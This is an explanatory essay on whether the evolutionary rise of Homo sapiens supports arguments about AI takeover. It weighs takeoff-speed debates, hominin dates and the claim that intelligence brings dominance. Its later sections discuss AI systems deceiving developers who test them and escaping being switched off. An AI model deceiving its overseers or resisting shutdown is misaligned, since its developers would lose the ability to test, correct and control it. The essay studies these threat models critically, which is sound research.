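# The rise of Homo sapiens as an analogy for AI takeover

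## The comparison and the three claims drawn from it

The rise of *Homo sapiens* is one of the standard analogies in writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In a short stretch of evolutionary time, one primate lineage came to dominate the planet. Many writers treat this as a precedent for AI takeover, a future in which AI systems, against human wishes, gain control over most of the resources and decisions that humans now control. They usually reason that humans owe their position to their intelligence, so more intelligent machines could end up with the same power over humans that humans have over the other apes.

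The best-known version concerns gorillas. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) writes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominant position to their cleverer brains. The fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would likewise depend on what the machines did. Bostrom adds that humans, unlike gorillas, get to make the first move, because they build the machines and can try to set the starting conditions.

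In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) named this worry the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Unlike Bostrom's version, Russell's includes the point that the apes gave rise to the species that overtook them, as humans would with AI. Russell also cites a much earlier form of the worry in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where the opponents of machinery warn that people will come to rank no higher relative to their machines than animals rank relative to people.

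In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) later states the same argument as two premises and a conclusion: intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species; humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence; therefore, humans face the problem of retaining power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. Power here means the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. By that definition, a gorilla has little power even when nobody wishes it harm, because whether it keeps its forest depends on what people want the forest for.

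Bostrom's gorillas illustrate what happens to the less intelligent party. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, use chimpanzees to show how little it took to open the gap in intelligence. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that human and chimpanzee brains look much alike inside. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra "engineering" module that would explain the moon landings. The main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger.

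### Three claims that can come apart

Because the human story is so familiar, people can easily draw three separate claims from it at once. The power claim is that the more intelligent kind of agent ends up controlling the fate of the less intelligent. The jump claim is that a small change in a mind's size or design can greatly increase what it can do. The pace claim is that, once this increase appears, control of the world shifts too quickly for others to respond. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false, as some imagined scenarios show.

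Suppose machines improve for two hundred years at an expensive crawl, with every small gain in ability costing a proportionate amount of hardware. They overtake people in one trade after another. Parliaments debate each step, have decades in which to reverse it, and never do, because the machines do the work better. By the end the machines settle what becomes of people. Here the power claim holds, but there was no jump, and humans had all the time they could have wanted. (Butler's anti-machinists feared something close to this, a bondage that would arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches".)

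Suppose a laboratory changes one component of a mediocre program and finds the next morning that it reasons better than any living scientist. The program answers people's questions, its owners can switch it off, and regulators license its use. A century later, humans still run everything. The jump claim is true in this scenario, even though humans never lose control.

A scenario in which only the pace claim holds is stranger. Engineers improve programs a little each year, but the programs remain much less intelligent than people. Because they are cheap, firms install billions of copies in power stations, ports and banks. One night the copies lock out their operators, and by the weekend nobody can get back in. Control has shifted too fast for anyone to respond, but no mind suddenly became more intelligent, and the less intelligent party won through its numbers and position.

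Writers who use the analogy do not all need the same claims. Russell's gorilla problem depends only on the power claim. He discusses the intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off a runaway series of improvements. He grants that there is no obvious way to prove that an explosion must happen, since returns to intelligence might diminish until the process peters out. Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeover is fairly likely, but they say that speed makes no difference to their conclusion, which requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans. On another page of the supplement, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say they are not claiming a sharp discontinuity in primate evolution. They write that human society diverged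 from chimpanzee society slowly at first and then quickly. Their best guess is that a similar gap lies ahead for machines, but their argument does not depend on one.

So showing that hominin brains (those of species on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee lineage) grew gradually does not weaken the central argument of either book. Likewise, even good evidence of a sudden leap in ability does not by itself show that whoever makes the leap will end up in charge. The jump and pace claims matter mostly because they bear on how much warning people would get. A loss of control that took two centuries would leave many chances to prevent it.

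### Takeoff, and why "slow" can mean a few years

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to transformative. People who argue about takeoff confuse how long it lasts with whether it contains a break.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a fairly exact definition of the break. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from its past trend. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a rating has been rising by 50 points a year and one release adds 250, the discontinuity is five years. AI Impacts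 gives an example from computer chess, where a jump in 2007 amounted to a bit over five years of progress at previous rates. Any such figure depends on which measure one follows and how one extends the old trend, which AI Impacts says it decides by judgement. The group also excludes measures that start from nothing, since the first scooter of any brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters.

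A change can be very quick without any break of this kind. Fast but continuous change still passes through intermediate stages, each with intermediate effects. AI Impacts notes that an intelligence explosion might be like this, with each step going only a little faster than the one before, though the result could look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

Chess shows how the same history can look smooth on one scale and abrupt on another. The LessWrong essay *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* cites figures from Andy Jones of Anthropic, an AI company, who says chess engines improved by a steady 50 Elo points a year for forty years. (Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts the score between them.) In his account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. These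 figures are not quite consistent, because by the usual Elo formula a swing from 90% to 10% takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at 50 points a year. The figure for 2000 is also hard to square with the 1997 defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by IBM's Deep Blue. Still, a steadily rising rating does take an engine from nearly always losing to nearly always winning within a small part of the field's history.

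In this literature, "slow takeoff" usually means a takeoff without a sudden break in the trend, though it can still happen quickly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide in a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A doubling now takes about 25 years, so annual growth would rise from roughly 3% to 19% and then to 100%.

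If world output rose from 100 to 200 over four years and then to 400 in the next year, the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test, even though the economy had quadrupled in five years. Four years is a short time for a legislature, though it is much longer than the "hard takeoff" that Russell takes from Bostrom, in which a machine's intelligence rises astronomically in days or weeks. Yudkowsky's own range for a fast takeoff runs from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, so the two camps nearly agree on duration. They disagree about whether anything visibly transformative happens before the decisive part. If it does, people can test systems slightly below human level, watch how they behave and bring governments in. Otherwise, all the safety work has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

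The dispute goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Hanson expected technologies to accumulate gradually, much as in the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with no single moment of change. Yudkowsky expected AI to surpass humans rapidly once researchers had built something human-like. In 2018 Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. That year AI Impacts also reviewed the reasons for expecting a discontinuity near AGI, listing the human case as "hominid variation". The group found none of the reasons convincing but called the question open. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated it in late 2021, in a long exchange of posts and chat logs that eventually turned to chimpanzees and humans. By then their positions were closer than the labels suggest, since Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about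 a one-in-three chance.

### What a single precedent can be used for

Much of the confusion in that exchange comes from people using the same case for different purposes. Some use it only to prove that something is possible, which takes only one real example. Humans prove that a physical process with no foresight can produce a mind that builds rockets, and that one species can come to control another's fate without anybody planning it. But if humans owe their position to something other than intelligence, they do not prove that intelligence can confer it. A proof that something is possible also does not show how likely that thing is, and it can support either side. AI Impacts observes that humans also prove that a process can reach human-level intelligence without going straight on to something far superior, which people usually attribute to the limits of biological hardware.

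Others use the human case as an analogy, arguing that the mechanism that produced the effect in apes is also at work in machines. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a threshold effect, which they illustrate with nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium smoothly raises the number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above it. After a thousand generations at 0.98, fewer than two neutrons remain for every billion at the start, while at 1.02 the starting number has multiplied by about 400 million. The individual collisions work the same way in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that brains may have crossed a similar threshold, and that "if it can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AIs too."

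The claim that includes "probably" needs more support than a proof that the outcome is possible. It requires knowing what caused the human gap and showing that AI development shares that cause. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows the cause. They mention communication, a grasp of abstract concepts, a mixture of many factors that each had to be good enough, or something nobody has thought of. They also allow that language and science may not work as thresholds for AI, which had some of both from the start. Christiano disputes that AI development shares the cause, on the grounds that evolution was not selecting for technology.

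Pace is harder still to transfer, because evolution and engineering happen on different timescales. Astral Codex Ten tries a conversion, while calling it very unlikely and forced. If evolutionary history began 500 million years ago and AI history in the mid-1950s, the seven million years between chimpanzee and human correspond to about one year of AI research. But the result depends almost entirely on the chosen starting point, and starting evolutionary history 70 million years ago instead gives nearly seven years.

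The human case can also serve as a member of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting probability for it. This requires choosing a membership rule before looking at the outcomes, and counting the cases where nothing dramatic happened. AI Impacts uses technologies in general as its class. It had verified only around five discontinuities larger than ten years of progress, with several more likely ones, so it starts from a very low probability of a discontinuity in any particular technology. Someone who classes AI with evolutionary steps, such as the one from chimpanzee to human, starts from a much higher probability. Astral Codex Ten uses an old name for the resulting exchange, "reference class tennis". One side says AI will be slow because the industrial revolution was slow, the other says it will be fast because the nuclear bomb was fast, and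 both can keep adding comparisons. The human case is especially weak here because a class of species that built a technological civilisation has only one member, and there is no obvious rule for what else to include.

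## How humans became dominant, and how long it took

Palaeoanthropologists keep revising the dates used to judge whether the human rise was a jump and whether it was fast. This table gives current dates, rounded.

| Milestone | Approximate date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | 6 to 8 million years ago | Recent genetic estimates run from 5.5 to 8.7 million |
| First flaked stone tools | 3.3 million years ago | The practice may be some 600,000 years older |
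| Brains clearly larger than an ape's | 2 million years ago | Some small-brained species survived until much later |
| Earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 years ago | Specialists disagree about which fossils qualify |
| Main spread out of Africa | 70,000 to 50,000 years ago | Earlier exits left little or no ancestry in living people |
| Farming | 12,000 years ago | It began separately in several regions, over thousands of years |
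| Cities | 5,500 years ago | Depends on what counts as a city |
| Industry | 250 years ago | Began in Britain and took over a century to spread widely |

### Tools and brains

Geneticists date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines by comparing the DNA of living apes and dividing the differences by an assumed mutation rate. That rate depends on factors such as the age at which ancestral apes bred, so estimates of the date vary widely. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *Parting ways* (d’Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) collects 202 published estimates, ranging from 1.3 to 14 million years. After excluding those too recent to fit well-accepted hominin fossils, it pools the estimates from whole genomes and gets 8.0 million years, with a 95% interval of 7.3 to 8.7 million.

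Fossils also set a minimum age for the split, since a fossil on either line must be younger than the split. *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, from Chad, lived about 7.2 million years ago. If it belongs on either line, the range from Yoo and colleagues is too recent, but its place in the family tree is controversial. The pooled figure could also be too recent, as d'Oliveira Coelho and colleagues point out, because studies with recent dates report smaller errors and so count for more in the average.

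Archaeologists have found no stone tools from roughly the first half of hominin history. The oldest known tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are dated to 3.3 million years ago, although some archaeologists doubt that they came from the dated layer. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, estimates from the spacing of known sites that toolmaking began closer to 3.9 million years ago. Oldowan tools, simple sharp flakes struck from a stone core, appear by 2.9 million years ago. Acheulean hand-axes, shaped on both faces, follow about 1.75 million years ago, and the more varied toolkits of the Middle Stone Age date from about 320,000 to 280,000 years ago. Key describes these transitions as gradual and overlapping. Up to 15 hominin species lived during the Oldowan, and the tools at its oldest site lay with teeth of *Paranthropus*, a side branch with massive jaws, so toolmaking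 was probably not limited to the human line.

Early stone tools hardly changed for very long periods. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) reports tools from three layers at Namorotukunan in Kenya, dated to 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years ago. The makers kept to the same methods for about 300,000 years, as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, while the landscape dried out. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* (2023) finds no directional change in Oldowan tools for well over a million years. It concludes that the Oldowan probably does not mark any improvement in hominin minds, and notes that orangutans can make such tools if given suitable stones. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (2025) finds an unbroken record in Africa from about 3.3 to 1.5 million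 years ago, so hominins were not repeatedly losing the craft and starting again.

Brains grew slowly as well. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, similar to a great ape's. *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals reached about 1,350 to 1,500. A threefold increase over three million years is about one doubling every 1.9 million years. Growth was not universal. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres and survived until about 50,000 years ago.

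Researchers disagree about why brains grew and about whether they grew steadily. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analysed the skull capacities of 285 fossil individuals, allowing for body size and for how the species were related. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, body weights and family trees. They found that relative brain size rose within species, and rose faster in later ones. This contradicts an older view that brains grew in short bursts separated by long standstills. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) defends a view closer to the older one, citing periods of stasis both in single regions and across the Old World.

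Both sides must sort broken skulls into species with uncertain boundaries. The analysis by Püschel and colleagues deals with that uncertainty more thoroughly, so gradual growth has better support. But even on the other view, growth was spread over millions of years, and no fossil evidence shows a single step from an ape-sized brain to a human-sized one.

### A burst of modern behaviour, or a slow assembly

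The oldest fossils that most specialists assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 315,000 years old. Researchers once thought these fossils were African Neanderthals about 40,000 years old, according to *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* (2022). *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* (2022) raised the age of the Omo Kibish fossils in Ethiopia from about 197,000 years to at least 233,000, give or take 22,000, by dating volcanic ash above them.

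Early skulls mix old and new features in different combinations at different sites. Some of the new features go back much further. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) describes jaws and teeth from Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, that combine primitive traits with some reminiscent of later *Homo sapiens*. *Homo sapiens* anatomy therefore seems to have developed over several hundred thousand years.

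In *The Dawn of Human Culture* (2002), written with Blake Edgar, the Stanford University archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic mutation about 50,000 years ago changed how the brain worked, perhaps by making fully modern language possible. Before then, in his account, people looked modern but behaved much like Neanderthals. Afterwards art, ornaments, complex bone tools and fishing became common, and people spread across the world. If Klein is right, the human record contains the kind of event the jump claim depends on, a small change in the brain with an enormous effect. But such a change might leave no mark on a skull, so he had to rely mostly on archaeology for evidence.

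Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks challenged this view in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They looked for each item in the supposed package separately in Africa. Blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange all appeared there in the Middle Stone Age, many of them tens of thousands of years before Klein's date, and at different times in different places. They argued that the revolution was an illusion created by looking at Europe, where *Homo sapiens* already had these habits on arrival. Klein replied that the early African examples were too few, and some too poorly dated, to show that modern behaviour was widespread.

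More recent evidence mostly favours McBrearty and Brooks. In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) cite recurrent signs of symbolic behaviour from between 130,000 and 71,000 years ago. They also used 479 dated layers from African sites to test whether people had begun to live in new kinds of habitat before leaving Africa. In 91 of 100 runs, a model in which people's climatic preferences changed over time did clearly better than one in which they stayed fixed. From about 70,000 years ago people moved further into forests and deserts, and this expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago. This gradual change began some 20,000 years before Klein's mutation, though the model cannot identify its cause. Hallett and colleagues also note that large, cumulative changes in the archaeological record came after 60,000 to 50,000 years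 ago, so Klein was right that change eventually sped up.

Work on structured populations helps explain why the African record is so patchy. In a structured population, local groups live apart for long periods and exchange genes and ideas when conditions allow. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues, 2026) simulated how climate would have divided and reconnected such groups over the past 200,000 years, and compared the results with the genomes of African hunter-gatherers. The comparison gave a 52% probability to a start across the whole continent, 26% to southern Africa, 21% to the north and 1% to the east. In the simulations, populations in southern Africa, eastern Africa and the Maghreb stayed large and connected enough for innovations to arise repeatedly and spread.

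Those probabilities are weak evidence about where the species began, because no ancient African genome is older than 15,000 years and all four starting points lead to almost the same population history from 200,000 years ago onwards. It is clearer that change was patchy, and that modern behaviour arrived at different times even within *Homo sapiens*. West Africans kept Middle Stone Age tools long after people in the east and south had given them up, and a skull from Iho Eleru in Nigeria, only about 11,000 to 13,000 years old, still has very archaic features.

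### The replacement of the Neanderthals

The Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia are the closest example of a human population replaced by another of similar ability. Their lineage split from that of *Homo sapiens* between about 765,000 and 550,000 years ago, and their brains were as large as ours.

For a long time *Homo sapiens* had no obvious advantage over other human species. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* (2024) lists signs of *Homo sapiens* in Europe about 210,000 years ago and in south-western Asia about 177,000 years ago. These early migrants left little or no ancestry in people alive today, and Neanderthals went on living in Eurasia for well over 100,000 years. Even the successful migration spread slowly. People left Africa about 70,000 to 60,000 years ago but did not expand across all of Eurasia until about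 45,000 years ago, according to *The Persian plateau served as hub for Homo sapiens* (2024), which argues that they lived mainly on and around the Persian plateau in the meantime.

*Homo sapiens* had reached southern Europe by 46,000 years ago, and the last Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago. *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (Higham et al., 2014) used radiocarbon dates from sites across Europe to estimate that the two groups overlapped for 2,600 to 5,400 years, or roughly 100 to 220 generations. In any one place, they may have overlapped only briefly or not at all.

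Homo sapiens and Neanderthals also had children together. *Evolution of Homo in the Middle and Late Pleistocene* (2022) puts Neanderthal ancestry at about 2 to 3% in everyone of non-African descent, and favours models of replacement with some interbreeding. Part of the Neanderthal population merged with the newcomers, but the small share of ancestry suggests that absorption does not fully explain the Neanderthals' disappearance.

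Many researchers think *Homo sapiens* outcompeted the Neanderthals through better equipment, a broader diet or larger social networks. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (2026) proposes that very small stone tools mark the migration that replaced both other hominins and earlier groups of *Homo sapiens*. Such an advantage need not be greater intelligence, since some of the people replaced were also *Homo sapiens*.

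Others attribute the Neanderthals' extinction to climate. *The archaeology of climate change* (2025) reports a correlation between the end of an abrupt cold spell about 47,000 years ago and both the extinction and the wide spread of *Homo sapiens*. But most dates put the last Neanderthals several thousand years later. Neanderthals had also survived earlier cold periods, so climate is a better explanation if something else had already weakened them.

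Neanderthals' small numbers might have been enough to cause their extinction. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) modelled Neanderthal populations without any competitor and found that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and bad luck could have driven them extinct. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) modelled two groups of equal ability and found that if migrants keep arriving from a large African population and few go the other way, the newcomers eventually replace the residents. These models don't prove that events went this way, but they show that complete replacement is possible without any advantage in intelligence, so the Neanderthal case is weaker support for the power claim than it first appears.

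### The human footprint

Human dominance over other animals is much easier to measure. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, says that humans have been the dominant species for at least several millennia, and that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of mammal biomass. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) gives almost the same total: 36% humans, 60% livestock and 4% wild mammals. These are shares of weight, so they are a poor guide to the number of species, and cattle account for much of the total. Humans make up only about one ten-thousandth of the biomass of all living things, most of which is plants.

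Farming is the main way people use land. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, it takes up about 4.8 billion hectares, more than a third of the world's land surface. Roughly two-thirds of this is pasture, and the rest is cropland.

Yet many of the largest animals had disappeared before anyone farmed. *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (Barnosky et al., 2004) counted losses among genera (groups of closely related species) of animals weighing more than 44 kilograms. Africa lost about a fifth of these genera and Eurasia just over a third, while the Americas and Australia each lost between 70% and 90%. Most of these losses occurred between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Treating such shares as probabilities, as some writers do, requires assumptions beyond the counts.

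The evidence that human hunters caused the extinctions is largely geographic. Losses were lightest in Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside hominins, and heaviest on continents that people reached late. The animals had also survived earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. On Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, mammoths outlived their mainland relatives by thousands of years and died out about 4,000 years ago. Christopher Sandom and colleagues (2014) compared extinctions around the world and found that the history of human settlement explained the pattern much better than climate did.

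Researchers who favour climate point out that many North American extinctions came at the end of the last ice age, when temperatures changed sharply. Archaeologists have also found few kill sites for most of the extinct species. Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt (2021) found that declines in large North American animals correlated with temperature but had no clear link to human population size. People were in North America by about 16,000 years ago, and footprints at White Sands in New Mexico may be more than 20,000 years old. If so, people lived alongside the extinct animals for thousands of years, which counts against a rapid slaughter.

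Hunting and climate change can also work together. Large animals breed slowly, so a little extra hunting can push a population into decline, especially after a changing climate has reduced its range. Climate change alone doesn't easily explain why losses differed so much between continents. But how much each cause contributed remains uncertain on every continent, particularly in North America.

### The same dates on different clocks

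If the human lineage is six million years old, then farming, which began 12,000 years ago, has existed for 0.2% of that history, or 480 generations of 25 years each. The next table scales the six million years to a single day ending at midnight and shows the number of generations alongside.

| Milestone | Time before midnight | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| First stone tools | 13 hours 12 minutes | 132,000 |
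| Earliest *Homo sapiens* | 1 hour 12 minutes | 12,000 |
| Spread out of Africa (50,000 years ago) | 12 minutes | 2,000 |
| Farming | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 480 |
| Cities | 1 minute 19 seconds | 220 |
| Industry | 4 seconds | 10 |

Uncertainty about the date of the chimpanzee split makes little difference to how sudden these changes look, but the choice of time scale makes much more. If the lineage is eight million years old, farming's share of it falls to 0.15%, and farming begins 2 minutes 10 seconds before midnight on the day-long clock. On that clock, everything from the spread out of Africa onwards looks sudden, but stone tools and larger brains do not. When time is counted in generations, farming and cities look slow, because each spread over many lifetimes. Only industry still looks quick, because it changed daily life within the memory of individual people.

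Counting births instead of years gives another answer. *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (Population Reference Bureau, 2022) roughly estimates that 117 billion people have been born, only about 9 billion of them before 8000 BC. By that measure, more than nine-tenths of human history falls in the age of farming.

These clocks also affect when the great leap seems to have happened. Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap in understanding and technology opened mainly between early humans and people today, through thousands of years of cultural change, long after the split from chimpanzees. The dates support his timing, since most of the visible difference in technology between people and chimpanzees appeared in the last few minutes of the day, when human brains were no longer growing.

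The pace claim depends on how quickly the other party can respond. Mammoths could respond to hunters only by moving away or evolving, and a few thousand years may have been too short for such slow-breeding animals. People can respond through laws and engineering, often within years or decades. A transition as slow as the spread of farming would give them hundreds of generations to act, while one as quick as industrialisation would give them about ten.

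## Does greater intelligence bring dominance?

The dates show when humans came to dominate other large animals, but they do not show what gave humans the power to do it. The power claim gives an answer, intelligence, and extends it to machines. It has three premises:

1. Humans control the fate of the other apes.
2. They have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. If AI systems became more intelligent than humans, they would stand in the same relation to humans as humans now do to other apes.

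AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out a similar argument, named for the idea that AI would be a second intelligent species on Earth. X-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Many writers take the second premise for granted. For example, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper arguing that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, says in passing that intelligence gave humans dominion over the planet, then discusses what might happen if they lost that dominion.

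### What counts as dominance

AI Impacts describes dominance in terms of who gets their way, as humans usually do when they and other animals want to use the same land. More generally, one kind of agent dominates another to the extent that, when they conflict, its choices determine what happens to the other, and not the reverse. Humans dominate gorillas almost completely but rats much less, since cities have trapped and poisoned rats for centuries without getting rid of them. Rats have survived because they are small and breed quickly, traits that humans lack.

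Dominance in this sense, like power in Russell's definition, doesn't require ill will, and it can even help the weaker party. Mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s because governments and conservationists protect them. People could withdraw that protection, so the recovery depends on human decisions as much as the decline of other gorillas does.

Dominance is also different from being numerous or lasting a long time. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence looks unimpressive by both standards. Bacteria contain about 70 gigatonnes of carbon, far more than all animals together. Horseshoe crabs have existed for some 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid impact ended the age of dinosaurs 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to have small bodies, broad diets and places to shelter.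 Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz grants that no species at the time was intelligent enough to foresee or deflect an asteroid.

These comparisons are sound, but they don't bear on the first premise. Horseshoe crabs have outlasted most other lineages, yet drug manufacturers now collect them in large numbers and bleed them to test injections for contamination. Klotz also cites a finding by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016) that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Most threats to mammals today come from people, so the finding partly reflects which animals cope worst with a dominant species.

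Klotz's more useful point is that a species can be dominant without being safe. Humans control most other large animals, but they have also built nuclear weapons and learned to engineer pathogens, dangers that less intelligent species such as horseshoe crabs never created. A machine that took control from humans might likewise destroy itself soon afterwards, but that would do little to help the humans.

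### Chimpanzees, mice and the threshold reply

The second premise is harder to defend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes the same objection with elephants and moths.

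*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) cites evidence that corvids, the family of crows and ravens, solve problems about as well as chimpanzees do. Neither corvids nor chimpanzees control other species. Humans are the only species with extensive control over others, and a great many species eat, avoid or ignore one another. If greater intelligence generally brought dominance, we would instead expect each species to control the less intelligent ones.

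A defender of the power claim can account for the mice, the moths and the crows by replying that intelligence brings control only above a threshold. A chimpanzee can kill a monkey, but it cannot decide how many monkeys there will be in ten years. To do that, an agent has to form long-term plans about another species, make tools to carry them out, and pass on what it learns. Until an animal reaches that level, extra intelligence helps it find food or win fights but does not let it begin to manage whole populations.

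This view also gives up the general rule that more intelligent agents control less intelligent ones. It relies on one known crossing of one threshold, which humans have already passed. What happened between a species above the threshold and the species below it is weak evidence of what would happen between two parties who are both above it. Vinding argues that the main differences between modern humans and chimpanzees, symbolic language and technology that accumulates, are steps from having none to having some, which nobody can repeat. A machine might improve human physics or harvest more energy, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics at all.

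The threshold reply therefore works only if a second threshold lies above human intelligence, or if differences in intelligence still decide who gets their way among agents who have passed the first. History gives some support to the second option. Klotz accepts that in conflicts between human societies, the one with better technology has tended to prevail over decades or centuries. But the people in those societies had the same native intelligence, so the cases show the value of better technology, however a society acquired it. The replacement of the Neanderthals gives little support either, since it may not have required any difference in intelligence.

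The premise also depends on what "intelligence" means. Some researchers define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This makes it almost true by definition that more intelligent agents get their way, but a program that writes excellent code and passes every exam may not yet count as more intelligent than a person. A narrower definition makes machines easier to classify but the premise less certain. AI Impacts gives the example of a calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but doesn't dominate people. Carlsmith uses a narrow definition, a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He doubts whether intelligence in this sense, even combined with culture and technology, is the best explanation of human control, since a person without any education might fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

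One version of the argument avoids most of this trouble. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher quoted by AI Impacts, writes that AIs will eventually become better than humans at the kinds of task through which humans keep control. Carlsmith's own argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering or persuasion. Mice are not a counterexample to this version, because chimpanzees were never better than mice at anything that would have let them govern mice. However, the human past gives this version very little support, because the history of apes cannot settle whether machines will become that good at those tasks or what they would do with the ability.

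### Whether makers keep control of what they make

Carlsmith thinks the third premise has a more important weakness. Like Bostrom, he points out that people, unlike apes, can shape the agents that might overtake them. People choose the training data and the tests, and they can change a system they dislike or refuse to deploy it.

Boudry and Friederich therefore see AI development as more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, and they can favour docility and obedience. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) restates the argument in reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that deceive people and gain power. The article argues that even in a ruthless market, buyers and developers select the AIs, and they have foresight and little reason to want a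 selfish product.

The usual reply is that people can have the means of control and still fail to use them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, but that competitive pressure can make the imperfect ones attractive. If ten companies each have a powerful system they only partly understand, any one of them can refuse to deploy its own, but it can't stop the other nine and may expect to lose its customers by waiting. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), there is no widely agreed solution to aligning and controlling advanced AI, so even a careful company might not know how to make its system safe.

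The domestication analogy has a further limit. Breeders select animals by their behavior, and a wolf cannot pretend to be tame to escape its pen. An AI system that understood how its developers were testing it might do something similar, and Carlsmith treats deception as one of the key risk factors in deployment. Switching off a system later could also be difficult. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, which a superintelligent machine could do much better.

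Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Their dispute with him is over how likely people are to lose control. Carlsmith, who takes the human advantage seriously, still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. He calls these estimates subjective and highly unstable, but they show that someone can reject a close parallel with chimpanzees and still be worried.

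### Whether humans could understand a more intelligent machine

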